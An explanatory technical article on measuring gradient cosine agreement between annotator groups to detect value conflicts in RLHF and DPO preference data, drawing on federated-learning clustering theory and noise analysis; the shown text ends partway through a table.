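# Using gradient agreement between annotator groups to detect conflicting values in preference data

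## What are preference data, annotator groups and gradients?

Developers train language models partly on human choices. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Many thousands of these comparisons make up a preference dataset, and training on it shifts a model towards the kind of response that raters picked. Developers usually pool all the raters' choices, as if the raters all wanted the same thing. Gradient agreement is a proposed check on that assumption. An analyst splits the raters into groups, computes how each group's choices would change the model's parameters, and measures whether the changes point in the same direction.

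### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to train a language model on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Third, they optimise the language model to produce responses that score highly. Developers now use RLHF alongside training on worked examples and on problems with checkable answers. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly contributes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and people can be expected to differ on these.

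Preference data always comes from a particular group of raters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) relied on 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people" and not to human values at large. Raters who had contributed no training data liked the result about as much as those who had. The researchers left open how the model would perform on inputs where people disagree about the right behaviour.

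Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A score gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of about 1.4 means four to one. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In other words, it minimises the loss

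$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose, $y_l$ the one the rater rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset. There is one score function for everybody. No term in the formula depends on who did the choosing.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the Bradley–Terry assumption but replaced the score with a quantity that comes from the language model itself:

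$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The loss keeps its earlier form, with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\theta$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model before preference training. The parameter $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from that reference. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger steps for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. This loss uses the same data as reward model training, so a group comparison can use either loss.

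### Two groups and a medical question

An annotator group is a set of raters whom an analyst treats together because they share a trait or a stated value, or have made similar choices in the past. Suppose groups A and B both compare answers to medical questions, such as whether a week of headaches calls for a scan. Each comparison is between a direct answer and a cautious one that emphasizes uncertainty and refers the user to a doctor. Group A picks the direct answer four times out of five, and group B picks the cautious one just as often.

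The groups are invented, but the split between them is realistic. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, reread part of a popular dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. As an example of differing criteria, they describe some raters preferring direct answers while others prefer follow-up questions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly points out that people may want caution in safety-critical domains but dislike it in casual conversation.

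A reward model trained only on group A's choices would learn a score gap of about 1.4 in favour of the direct answer, and one trained only on group B's would learn the same gap in the opposite direction. A model trained on equal numbers of choices from both groups would learn a gap of zero, just as it would from raters who tossed coins. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin between two responses. Pooling therefore makes two groups with firm, opposite preferences look the same as one group with no preference.

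### Gradients, cosines and influence

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1}, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_2}, \dots\right).$$

It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes a small step the other way. For a large model the list has billions of entries. The group gradient is the average gradient over one group's comparisons. For group A, with $n_A$ comparisons and loss $\ell_i$ on comparison $i$,

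$$g_A = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A} \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i(\theta),$$

and a small step against $g_A$ lowers group A's loss. (The next section takes this average apart.) Gradient agreement is the cosine of the angle between two group gradients,

$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A \rVert\, \lVert g_B \rVert},$$

which runs from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to −1 for opposite ones. Dividing by the two lengths removes the size of the gradients and leaves only direction.

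After a step of size $\eta$ against $g_A$, group B's loss falls by roughly $\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$. If the product is positive, learning from group A also helps the model predict group B's choices, but if it is negative, learning from A makes those predictions worse.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built a method called TracIn on this approximation. It adds up the products of a training example's gradient and a test example's gradient during training. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the approximation correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step. This is reassuring, but the approximation may not hold as well for a reward model, which is very different from a digit classifier. The practical version of TracIn uses only a few saved checkpoints, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*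 (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that this may reduce accuracy.

Influence is the broader notion: an estimate of how giving some training data more weight would change the loss on chosen test data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, define it as a derivative,

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{d\,L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{\epsilon})}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0},$$

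where $\hat\theta_{\epsilon}$ are the parameters that training would reach if example $z$ carried a little extra weight $\epsilon$. They estimate it without retraining by bringing in the curvature of the loss, which a later section covers. In the group setting $z$ stands for A's comparisons and $z_{\text{test}}$ for B's. The signs are a trap for the unwary. A negative value in Koh and Liang's definition means that the extra weight would help, whereas in TracIn a positive value means help.

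If a rater from A and a rater from B judge the same pair and choose differently, their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the gradient. The same would happen if both raters wanted the same thing and one of them clicked the wrong button.

### Why raters disagree

Group B may believe that software should never replace a doctor. That would be a value conflict, a stable difference in what the groups want from a response that clearer instructions or more care would not remove. But group B's choices could also come from taste, if the cautious answers happen to be longer and better laid out. The prompt could also be unclear, since raters may read a question about a safe dose differently depending on whether they imagine a nurse or a worried parent asking it. Finally, the raters may have been tired and guessed. Errors from slips,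 haste and guessing are called label noise.

Raw agreement rates do little to separate these causes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, labelers who compared summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own earlier comparisons after three days, without seeing their first choices, and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The tasks differ and the second sample is tiny, so the difference between the two figures isn't meaningful. But they show that a good deal of the apparent disagreement between people could come from individuals being inconsistent in their own choices.

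In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, preprint 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the most detailed account of why raters disagree in preference data. They obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness. After excluding pairs where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that raters split on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of the split pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. One pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

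| Class | What raters split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Two valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities of the model | 4% | 4% |
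| Refusals | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One kind of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate output, mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. The table supports a narrower conclusion about value conflicts, because length and layout dominate, and these are matters of taste. The categories closest to a value conflict, safety and refusals, are frequent in MultiPref but nearly absent from HelpSteer2. A dataset can reveal only the conflicts that its prompts provoke, and MultiPref takes some of its prompts from a harmlessness dataset.

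The causes are also the researchers' interpretations of the pairs, on which they agreed moderately well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.59 and 0.58). The "errors" class covers faults in the responses that some raters missed or weighed differently. The taxonomy has no category for hasty ratings, so it is weak evidence of how much label noise there is.

A good reward model should score two responses further apart when raters are unanimous than when they split. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models do this, using 500 held-out pairs per dataset. They measured it with AUROC, which here is the chance that a model marks a split pair as more contested than a unanimous one. Guessing scores 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority vote. Models that predict a distribution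 of scores did better, but their best scores were still a modest 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings often fall into clusters or opposite poles, whereas simple noise would scatter them around a mean. It also reports that a model that outputs whole distributions shows more separate peaks on more contested examples. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), with 25 human labels per response, found that the scores of reward models and of language models acting as judges track human ratings much less well where raters disagree. One popular approach is to predict a mean and a variance for each score, but Fang and colleagues proved that such a model cannot recover both from comparisons alone. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged. Two coarse quality labels per response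 solve the problem.

Recorded choices may not be preferences at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, for cases where one person had scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 such cases, the researchers classed 25 as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences that the rater had formed on the spot. They selected only inconsistent scores, so these proportions do not describe PRISM as a whole.

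Their warning about wording matters more for group comparisons. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will be consistent, so repeating the test won't show that they are answering different questions. Better instructions would remove this difference, so even if it is stable, it is not a value conflict.

Forcing annotators to choose between responses can also make groups look opposed when they aren't. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses separately, with three participants per prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. Groups A and B might likewise both accept either medical answer, and differ only because the form made them choose.

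Annotators in the same group may not share a view. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) caution that group identity does not uniformly predict how an individual will judge.

### Comparing groups that rated different items

When two groups have rated the same pairs, an analyst can count how often they choose differently. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, did this for MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The same count was impossible for PRISM because each conversation belongs to one participant, so no two people rate the same item. According to Jha, few preference datasets have several raters per item and a record of who chose what.

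Gradients can be compared even when two groups have rated no pairs in common. Suppose group A has rated only questions about headaches and group B only questions about drug doses. Both sets of choices produce a gradient over the same parameters of the same model, so we can compute the cosine between the two gradients. Computing separate gradients is also practical. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) did this for datasets rather than groups of people. It trained one reward model on several preference datasets, including summaries and chat, computed a gradient for each dataset in every batch, and used the gradients to reweight the datasets. However, the cosine can reflect the items as well as the raters, so a low cosine between groups A and B might come from the topics alone.

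## When do two groups' gradients point in opposite directions?

Two groups' gradients point in opposite directions when the groups' disagreement outweighs the error the model still makes for both of them. That error shrinks as the model learns, so the cosine between their gradients can fall during training even if neither group's preferences change. At the pooled optimum, the gradient of the loss over all the data is zero, so if the two groups together make up the dataset, their gradients have a cosine of −1 almost regardless of their preferences.

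### A single comparison

Fix an order for the two responses in a comparison. Let the label $y$ be 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 if the rater picks the second, and let $s$ be the first response's score minus the second's. The model predicts that the rater will pick the first response with probability $q = \sigma(s)$. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = (q - y)\,h, \qquad h = \nabla_\theta\, s.$$

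The residual $q - y$ is the model's prediction error. The vector $h$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the first response's score fastest relative to the second's.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses this form of the DPO gradient to decide which comparisons people should label. Its labels are grouped by objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, instead of by rater group, but the algebra is the same. The direction $h$ depends only on the model and the pair of responses, so a label can change only the residual.

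Since $q$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the residual changes sign with the label, so opposite choices on one pair give gradients with a cosine of exactly −1. An analyst who already has both labels learns nothing more from calculating this cosine.

If a share $p_A$ of group A's raters pick the first response, the group's average gradient on that comparison is $(q - p_A)\,h$. In the medical example, group A picks the direct answer 80% of the time and group B 20%. If the model predicts 50%, the residuals are −0.3 for A and 0.3 for B, so the cosine is −1. If it predicts 95%, the residuals are 0.15 and 0.75. Training on either group's data would then lower the prediction, so the cosine is 1 even though the groups disagree as much as before. On a single comparison, the cosine is −1 only when the model's prediction lies between the two groups' rates.

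A toy experiment outside machine learning proper shows the same behaviour. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (Ibrahim, 2026) trained simulated electrical networks to output 1 for one input and 0 for another, and compared this task's gradient with a second task's. When the second task reversed the two targets, the gradients were opposite at every checkpoint. When its targets were milder, the cosine between the gradients varied a good deal. This is probably because the network's two outputs always add up to one, by Kirchhoff's laws, so the network has only one number to learn. The cosine flips from 1 to −1 as that number passes the second task's target.

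Ibrahim also measured how much training on the second task damaged performance on the first. A simple measure of whether the two tasks' targets agreed had a correlation of −0.94 with this damage, compared with −0.69 for the gradient cosine. So when two groups have rated the same comparisons, it makes sense to compare their labels before their gradients.

### Across different comparisons

Gradients contain more information than labels once the two groups' comparisons differ. Multiplying out the two group gradients gives

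$$g_A \cdot g_B = \frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in B} (q_i - y_i)(q_j - y_j)\; h_i \cdot h_j.$$

The residuals come from the choices, and the model determines the products $h_i \cdot h_j$. A training step of size $\eta$ on comparison $i$ changes the score difference on comparison $j$ by about $-\eta\,(q_i - y_i)\,h_i \cdot h_j$. The product therefore measures how the model generalises from one comparison to the other.

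Suppose again that group A has rated only questions about headaches and group B only questions about drug doses, and that every pair lists the direct answer first. If the model represents caution similarly for both topics, $h_i \cdot h_j$ is positive. Group A's preference for directness and group B's preference for caution then push the model in opposite directions, and we can use the cosine to detect a disagreement that we couldn't find by counting labels. But if the model treats the topics as unrelated, these products are close to zero, and so is the dot product of the group gradients, however deeply the groups disagree.

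*On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) derives these interactions for a simplified model that trains only its last layer and gives one-token responses. In its formula, the effect of one comparison on another is the residual multiplied by two factors. The first depends on whether the comparisons have the same chosen and rejected responses. It is 2 if both match and 0 if all four responses are different. The second is the dot product of the model's internal representations of the two prompts. Longer responses add further terms, each of which also contains a dot product of representations.

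Im and Li then looked at how the language model Llama-2-7B represents statements that express different personas, such as being averse to risk. Representations of different personas had a high average cosine, but most of this came from a component that all the statements shared. After subtracting it, Im and Li found average cosines close to zero. In a comparison between groups, preferences on unrelated topics may therefore barely interact, and the interaction that remains may come from features shared by all text rather than from anything like a value.

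How far a model generalises also changes during training. *Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) measured the gradient alignment between pairs of examples, mainly in image classifiers. At first, a gradient step on one image helped only with images of the same class. Alignment between classes then grew as the network learned features that several classes share. When the network began to overfit, alignment fell back towards zero, even within a class. A cosine near zero from an overfitted reward model is therefore weak evidence about the raters.

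### Shared error and disagreement

The role of training is easiest to see when both groups rate the same $n$ comparisons equally often. Let $p_{A,i}$ and $p_{B,i}$ be the shares of each group that pick the first response in comparison $i$. Define two vectors:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big(q_i - \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{A,i} + p_{B,i})\Big)\,h_i, \qquad u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{A,i} - p_{B,i})\,h_i.$$

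The vector $m$ is the gradient of the pooled loss. It represents the model's shared error, the gap between its predictions and the average of the two groups. The vector $u$ represents the groups' disagreement as the model registers it. Substituting these into the group gradients gives

$$g_A = m - u, \qquad g_B = m + u, \qquad g_A \cdot g_B = \lVert m \rVert^2 - \lVert u \rVert^2.$$

The cosine is negative exactly when $u$ is longer than $m$, whatever the angle between them. When they are perpendicular, its value is

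$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2 - \lVert u \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

Two groups' gradients can go from agreeing to opposing each other during training even if the groups disagree by the same amount throughout. If the disagreement has length 1, the cosine is 0.8 when the shared error has length 3, 0 when training has reduced the shared error to 1, and −0.92 when it has fallen to 0.2. For example, early in training the reward model may still score a garbled answer as highly as a clear one. Groups A and B would both correct that, so their gradients mostly agree. After the model has learned to prefer clear answers, the main thing left to learn is whether to be direct or cautious, and on that question the groups' gradients point in opposite directions.

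A positive cosine early in training therefore can't rule out a conflict, and a cosine is hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports the stage of training. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) illustrates this with two made-up loss functions whose gradients have a cosine of 1 at $\theta = -20$ and −1 at $\theta = 5$.

The length of $u$ looks like a better measure of disagreement because it leaves out the shared error. Researchers in federated learning, which trains one model on data spread over many devices, already use a closely related quantity called gradient diversity. It is the average squared distance between each participant's gradient and the pooled gradient, which equals $\lVert u \rVert^2$ for two equal groups.

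However, this length also changes during training. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) tracked gradient diversity while training a small language model with DPO on five separate sets of 120 comparisons. Gradient diversity started at about 1,500, fell to about 350 within ten rounds of training and ended between 150 and 200, although the data stayed the same. Each participant also had a small private add-on to the model, which could absorb some of its particular preferences, but Jiang and Sarkar attribute part of the fall to general training progress. Because the five sets contained different comparisons, gradient diversity here reflects differences in the comparisons as well as differences in preferences.

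Because $u$ is an average, it can also be zero even when the groups disagree. Suppose group A wants caution about headaches and directness about doses, and group B wants the reverse. If the model has a single feature for caution and treats both topics alike, the differences cancel and $u$ is zero, so the two groups have identical gradients despite disagreeing on every question.

### Why the cosine is −1 at the pooled optimum

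Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the shares of the data that come from each group. At the pooled optimum the total gradient is zero:

$$a_A\, g_A + a_B\, g_B = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_A = -\frac{a_B}{a_A}\, g_B.$$

At the pooled optimum, the combined gradient is zero, so the two groups' gradients point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. This is true whatever the raters' values. If we split one population of raters into two random halves and train on both, the halves will differ slightly by chance, so their gradients won't be exactly zero and will have a cosine of −1 at the pooled optimum.

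Only the lengths of the gradients can distinguish the random halves from a real conflict, and the cosine discards length. The halves' gradients shrink as each half gets more data, but the gradients of conflicting groups do not, provided the model picks up the conflict. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) criticizes the cosine as a general measure of alignment for the same reason. It amplifies small gradients, possibly overstating their importance, and is undefined when a gradient is zero.

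The equation also implies that if group A supplies 90% of the comparisons, group B's gradient is nine times as long as group A's. The pooled model is close to what the majority wants, but training it only on the minority's comparisons would still change it a great deal.

Training often stops before the optimum because, as Im and Li point out, developers usually run DPO for a limited number of steps. The shared error is then still nonzero, and the cosine between the gradients of random halves can fall anywhere between 1 and −1, depending on how large that error is relative to the sampling noise. Interpreting an observed cosine therefore requires a baseline from random splits, which the next section describes.

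Both groups' gradients have to come from the same model with the same parameters. If you train a separate model for each group, each group's gradient is zero at its own optimum, so the gradients of opposed groups become indistinguishable. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) shows this failure in a simple clustering algorithm that compares gradients taken at each participant's own parameters.

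### Clustered Federated Learning

The most developed theory of opposed gradients at the pooled optimum comes from federated learning, in which each client device computes an update from its own data and a server averages the updates without seeing the data. In *Clustered Federated Learning*, Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019) asked how to detect, from the updates alone, that a single model cannot work well for every client.

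One of their motivating examples, which they call "varying preferences", is very close to preference data. Each client has photographs of faces, and they jointly train a classifier of attractiveness. If half the clients find people with glasses attractive and the other half find them unattractive, no single model can predict both halves' judgments. The example is a thought experiment, and they did not test the method on human preferences.

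Sattler and colleagues call clients congruent if one setting of the parameters minimises every client's loss at once, and incongruent if none does. Clients can be incongruent because they label the same input differently, or because the model is too small. For example, teenagers and elderly people write different text messages, and a small model may be unable to predict both kinds even though neither group contradicts the other. Incongruence alone therefore doesn't establish a value conflict.

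Their algorithm first trains one model on everybody and then applies two tests to the lengths of the gradients:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i a_i\, g_i \Big\rVert < \varepsilon_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_i \lVert g_i \rVert > \varepsilon_2,$$

where $a_i$ is client $i$'s share of the data. The first checks that training has nearly reached the pooled optimum. The second checks that at least one client is still far from its own optimum. If both hold, the server computes the cosine between every pair of clients. It divides the clients into two clusters so that the highest cosine across the divide is as low as possible. The algorithm then trains each cluster separately and repeats the procedure.

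The second test solves the problem of random halves. When clients draw their data from one population, their gradients shrink towards zero apart from sampling noise, so the server keeps them together if the threshold allows for that noise.

A separation theorem shows how noisy clients' gradients can be before their cosines no longer guarantee a correct split by population. Let $\gamma$ be the length of the noise in a client's gradient divided by the length of the gradient it would have with unlimited data. The theorem requires $\gamma$ to be below 1. If there are two underlying populations and every client has the same $\gamma$, the cosine between two clients' gradients is at least $1 - 2\gamma^2$ when they come from the same population and at most $-(1 - 2\gamma^2)$ when they don't. With $\gamma = 0.5$, these bounds are 0.5 and −0.5. A correct split is guaranteed as long as $\gamma$ is below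 about 0.71. For random halves of one population, the gradient with unlimited data is zero, so the measured gradients are all noise and the theorem doesn't apply.

The bounds describe the worst case, and random noise in many dimensions rarely points in the most harmful direction. In simulations with 100 random dimensions, Sattler and colleagues found that the split was almost always correct even when the noise vector was longer than the true gradient.

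Their main experiments used image classification with 20 clients in four clusters. Every client in a cluster had the same two labels swapped. For example, one cluster might have 1 and 7 swapped, and another 3 and 5. The clusters therefore had similar images but different labels for some of them. On handwritten digits, the method found a correct split with as few as 20 images per client. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it needed about 500. With somewhat more data per client, about ten rounds of joint training were enough, so the model didn't have to be very close to the optimum. Comparing the updates from three passes through the data worked better than comparing exact gradients.

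In a harder version, all ten CIFAR-10 labels were scrambled differently for each of the four clusters. The joint model stalled at about 20% accuracy, but after three splits, accuracy was close to 60%.

These results show that gradient directions can separate groups when the conflict is large and the labels are consistent. Preference data has smaller conflicts and less consistent labels. Two clusters with different swaps contradict each other on about two images in five, but MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers contradicted each other on fewer than one in ten of the pairs where each group was unanimous. The clients also never mislabel an image by accident, while human raters are often inconsistent. Separating rater groups would probably take far more comparisons than the clients needed images.

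Another experiment tested whether gradient lengths can distinguish clients that label items differently from clients that hold different items. In the first condition, one client held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9. Over 1,000 rounds, the lengths of their gradients fell towards zero, because one model could learn all ten digits. In the second condition, both clients held a random mix of digits with conflicting labels. The pooled gradient still approached zero, but the clients' own gradients stopped shrinking and even grew.

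This result means the test can miss a conflict between rater groups that share no items. If group A rates only answers about headaches and group B only answers about doses, a large enough model can learn to be direct on one topic and cautious on the other. Both gradients then vanish, and the test classes the groups as congruent, even if each would have rejected the other's choices. Without shared items, the gradients conflict only if the model generalises from one topic to the other, and training to the optimum can remove that conflict.

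Differences in items can also produce a split between groups whose values don't conflict. Sattler and colleagues gave each of 20 clients news articles on one of four topics and trained a small network to predict the next word. The algorithm recovered the four topics, and the clients' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from about 43 to below 36. This improvement doesn't show that the sports clients wanted something different from the business clients.

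*Efficient Distribution Similarity Identification in Clustered Federated Learning via Principal Angles* (Vahidian, Morafah and colleagues, 2022) used the algorithm as a baseline. In the main test, each client held correctly labeled images from only a fifth of the classes. The algorithm reached 51.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 49.8% for simply averaging all clients' updates, but only 40.3% against 53.7% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is hard to reconcile with the original claim that the method always does at least as well as ordinary federated learning, a claim that relies on the option of returning to the joint model. It also suggests that gradient cosines are a poor guide when clients differ in their items. *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) similarly notes that clustering methods sometimes group clients mainly by their mix of labels.

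### Three or more groups

With three or more groups, the weighted gradients still add up to zero at the pooled optimum, but no two of them have to be opposite. Three groups of equal size whose gradients have equal lengths must have gradients 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between each pair is −0.5. More generally, $k$ groups with equal sizes and gradient lengths have an average cosine of $-1/(k-1)$. Ten random subsets of one population will therefore have an average cosine of around −0.11 at the optimum, so a slightly negative average like this is not evidence of disagreement between groups.

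Every group with a nonzero gradient must still have a negative cosine with at least one other group, because otherwise nothing would cancel its gradient. But dividing the groups cleanly becomes harder as the number of groups grows. Sattler and colleagues prove that $k$ gradients can always be divided into two sets so that the cosine between gradients in different sets is at most $\cos(\pi/(k-1))$. This limit is −1 for two groups but 0.5 for four, so gradients in different sets may point in broadly similar directions. With more groups, the separation theorem also holds only for smaller amounts of noise.

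| Groups | Average cosine at the pooled optimum (equal sizes and lengths) | Highest cosine across the best divide, without noise | Noise ratio $\gamma$ below which the split is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Comparing each group with all the others combined doesn't help, because this is the two-group problem again. At the pooled optimum, the cosine between any group's gradient and the gradient of the rest is −1.

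When clients are split in several stages, early mistakes also carry over into later stages. Werner and colleagues constructed a case with three clients, in which the second and third belong together but the third has a noisy gradient. At the pooled optimum, the first client's gradient is 0.25 and the second's is −0.25. The third's is −0.75 half of the time and 0.25 the other half. When it is 0.25, it has the wrong sign, and the algorithm separates the third client from the second. *FedDAG* (2026) notes that the recursive procedure cannot merge clusters again, so later rounds can't repair the error.

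## How is gradient agreement measured so that the number means something?

Noise usually makes the measured cosine between two groups' gradients much closer to zero than it would be with unlimited data. In an example below, a true cosine of −0.8 is measured as about −0.04. To interpret such a number, an analyst has to estimate the noise in the gradients and measure the cosine between two random groups of raters on the same data.

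### Groups, items and checkpoints

Analysts should choose the groups before they compute any gradients. They can divide the same raters by age, country, profession or stated values, and if they try enough divisions, one will show a striking difference by chance. Ten pairs of groups, compared at five checkpoints and in four parts of the model, give 200 cosines. About ten of these would pass a 5% significance test even if no two groups differed. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), which presents a framework for testing whether rater groups disagree, reports the significance of each result both without correcting for the number of tests and with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

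If an analyst clusters raters by their choices and then computes gradients from the same choices, the clusters' gradients will differ even if every rater was guessing. The clusters and the gradients therefore have to come from separate sets of comparisons.

The gradients should come from held-out comparisons, because at the pooled optimum the gradients from any two halves of the training data have a cosine of −1. Ideally both groups rate the same held-out items, because a difference in items can lower the cosine by itself.

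The analyst also has to choose checkpoints in advance. The cosine can change sign during training as the model's shared error shrinks, so someone who chooses a checkpoint afterwards could pick one that supports either conclusion. It is better to report the cosine at several checkpoints, along with the length of the pooled gradient at each, which shows how much shared error remains. This takes little compute. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, compared gradients between 35 small question-answering datasets at 29 checkpoints in roughly 30 GPU-hours total.

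### Which parameters to include

If developers will train all of a model's parameters, the natural choice is to measure agreement using the gradient over all of them. If they will train only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model, only the adapter's gradient affects what the model learns. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, uses pairs of matrices. One matrix in each pair starts at zero, so the other has a zero gradient at the first step. Developers should therefore measure agreement after adapter training has begun.

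Using the gradient of a single layer takes much less compute. In a reward model with a linear final layer, that layer's gradient for a comparison is the residual multiplied by the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses, so it can be computed without backpropagating through the network. But it only partly substitutes for the full gradient. *LESSER* (2026), a study of how to select training data, ranked candidate examples by the cosine between their gradients and those of a target task. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the ranking from the output layer had a median correlation of 0.52 with the ranking from the full gradient. Adding half of the model's other blocks raised this to only 0.65. The examples were instructions with model answers, so the figures may differ for preference data, but they suggest that analysts shouldn't treat a last-layer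 cosine as an estimate of the full one.

Kim and colleagues left out the tables that convert words to vectors and back, so that two datasets could not look similar just because their answers used the same words. The same precaution makes sense for rater groups that tend to choose responses with different vocabulary.

Finally, the analyst has to decide how to weight the raters. A plain average over comparisons gives more weight to people who rated more, while averaging within each rater first weights everyone equally. Either is defensible, but they can give different cosines.

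### Why raw cosines are close to zero

The large number of parameters in a model is a common explanation for gradient cosines near zero, but it explains them only for unrelated gradients, not for strongly related ones. Two independent random directions in $P$ dimensions have a cosine with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{P}$, which is 0.00001 for ten billion parameters.

The reason for that is noise. Each group's measured gradient is its true gradient $\mu$, the average over unlimited comparisons, plus a sampling error. If $V$ is the total variance of a single comparison's gradient, summed over all parameters, the error from $n$ independent comparisons has an expected squared length of $V/n$. When the two groups' errors are independent, they add nothing to the dot product on average, but they make both vectors longer:

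$$\cos(g_A, g_B) \approx \frac{\mu_A \cdot \mu_B}{\sqrt{\left(\lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 + V_A/n_A\right)\left(\lVert \mu_B \rVert^2 + V_B/n_B\right)}}.$$

Suppose each group's true gradient has a squared length of 1, the true cosine is −0.8, and $V$ is 10,000. With 500 comparisons per group, the noise has a squared length of 10,000/500 = 20. Each measured gradient then has a squared length of about 21, and the measured cosine is about −0.8/21 = −0.04. More comparisons bring it closer to the truth, but slowly:

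| Comparisons per group | Squared length of the noise | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | −0.04 |
| 2,000 | 5 | −0.13 |
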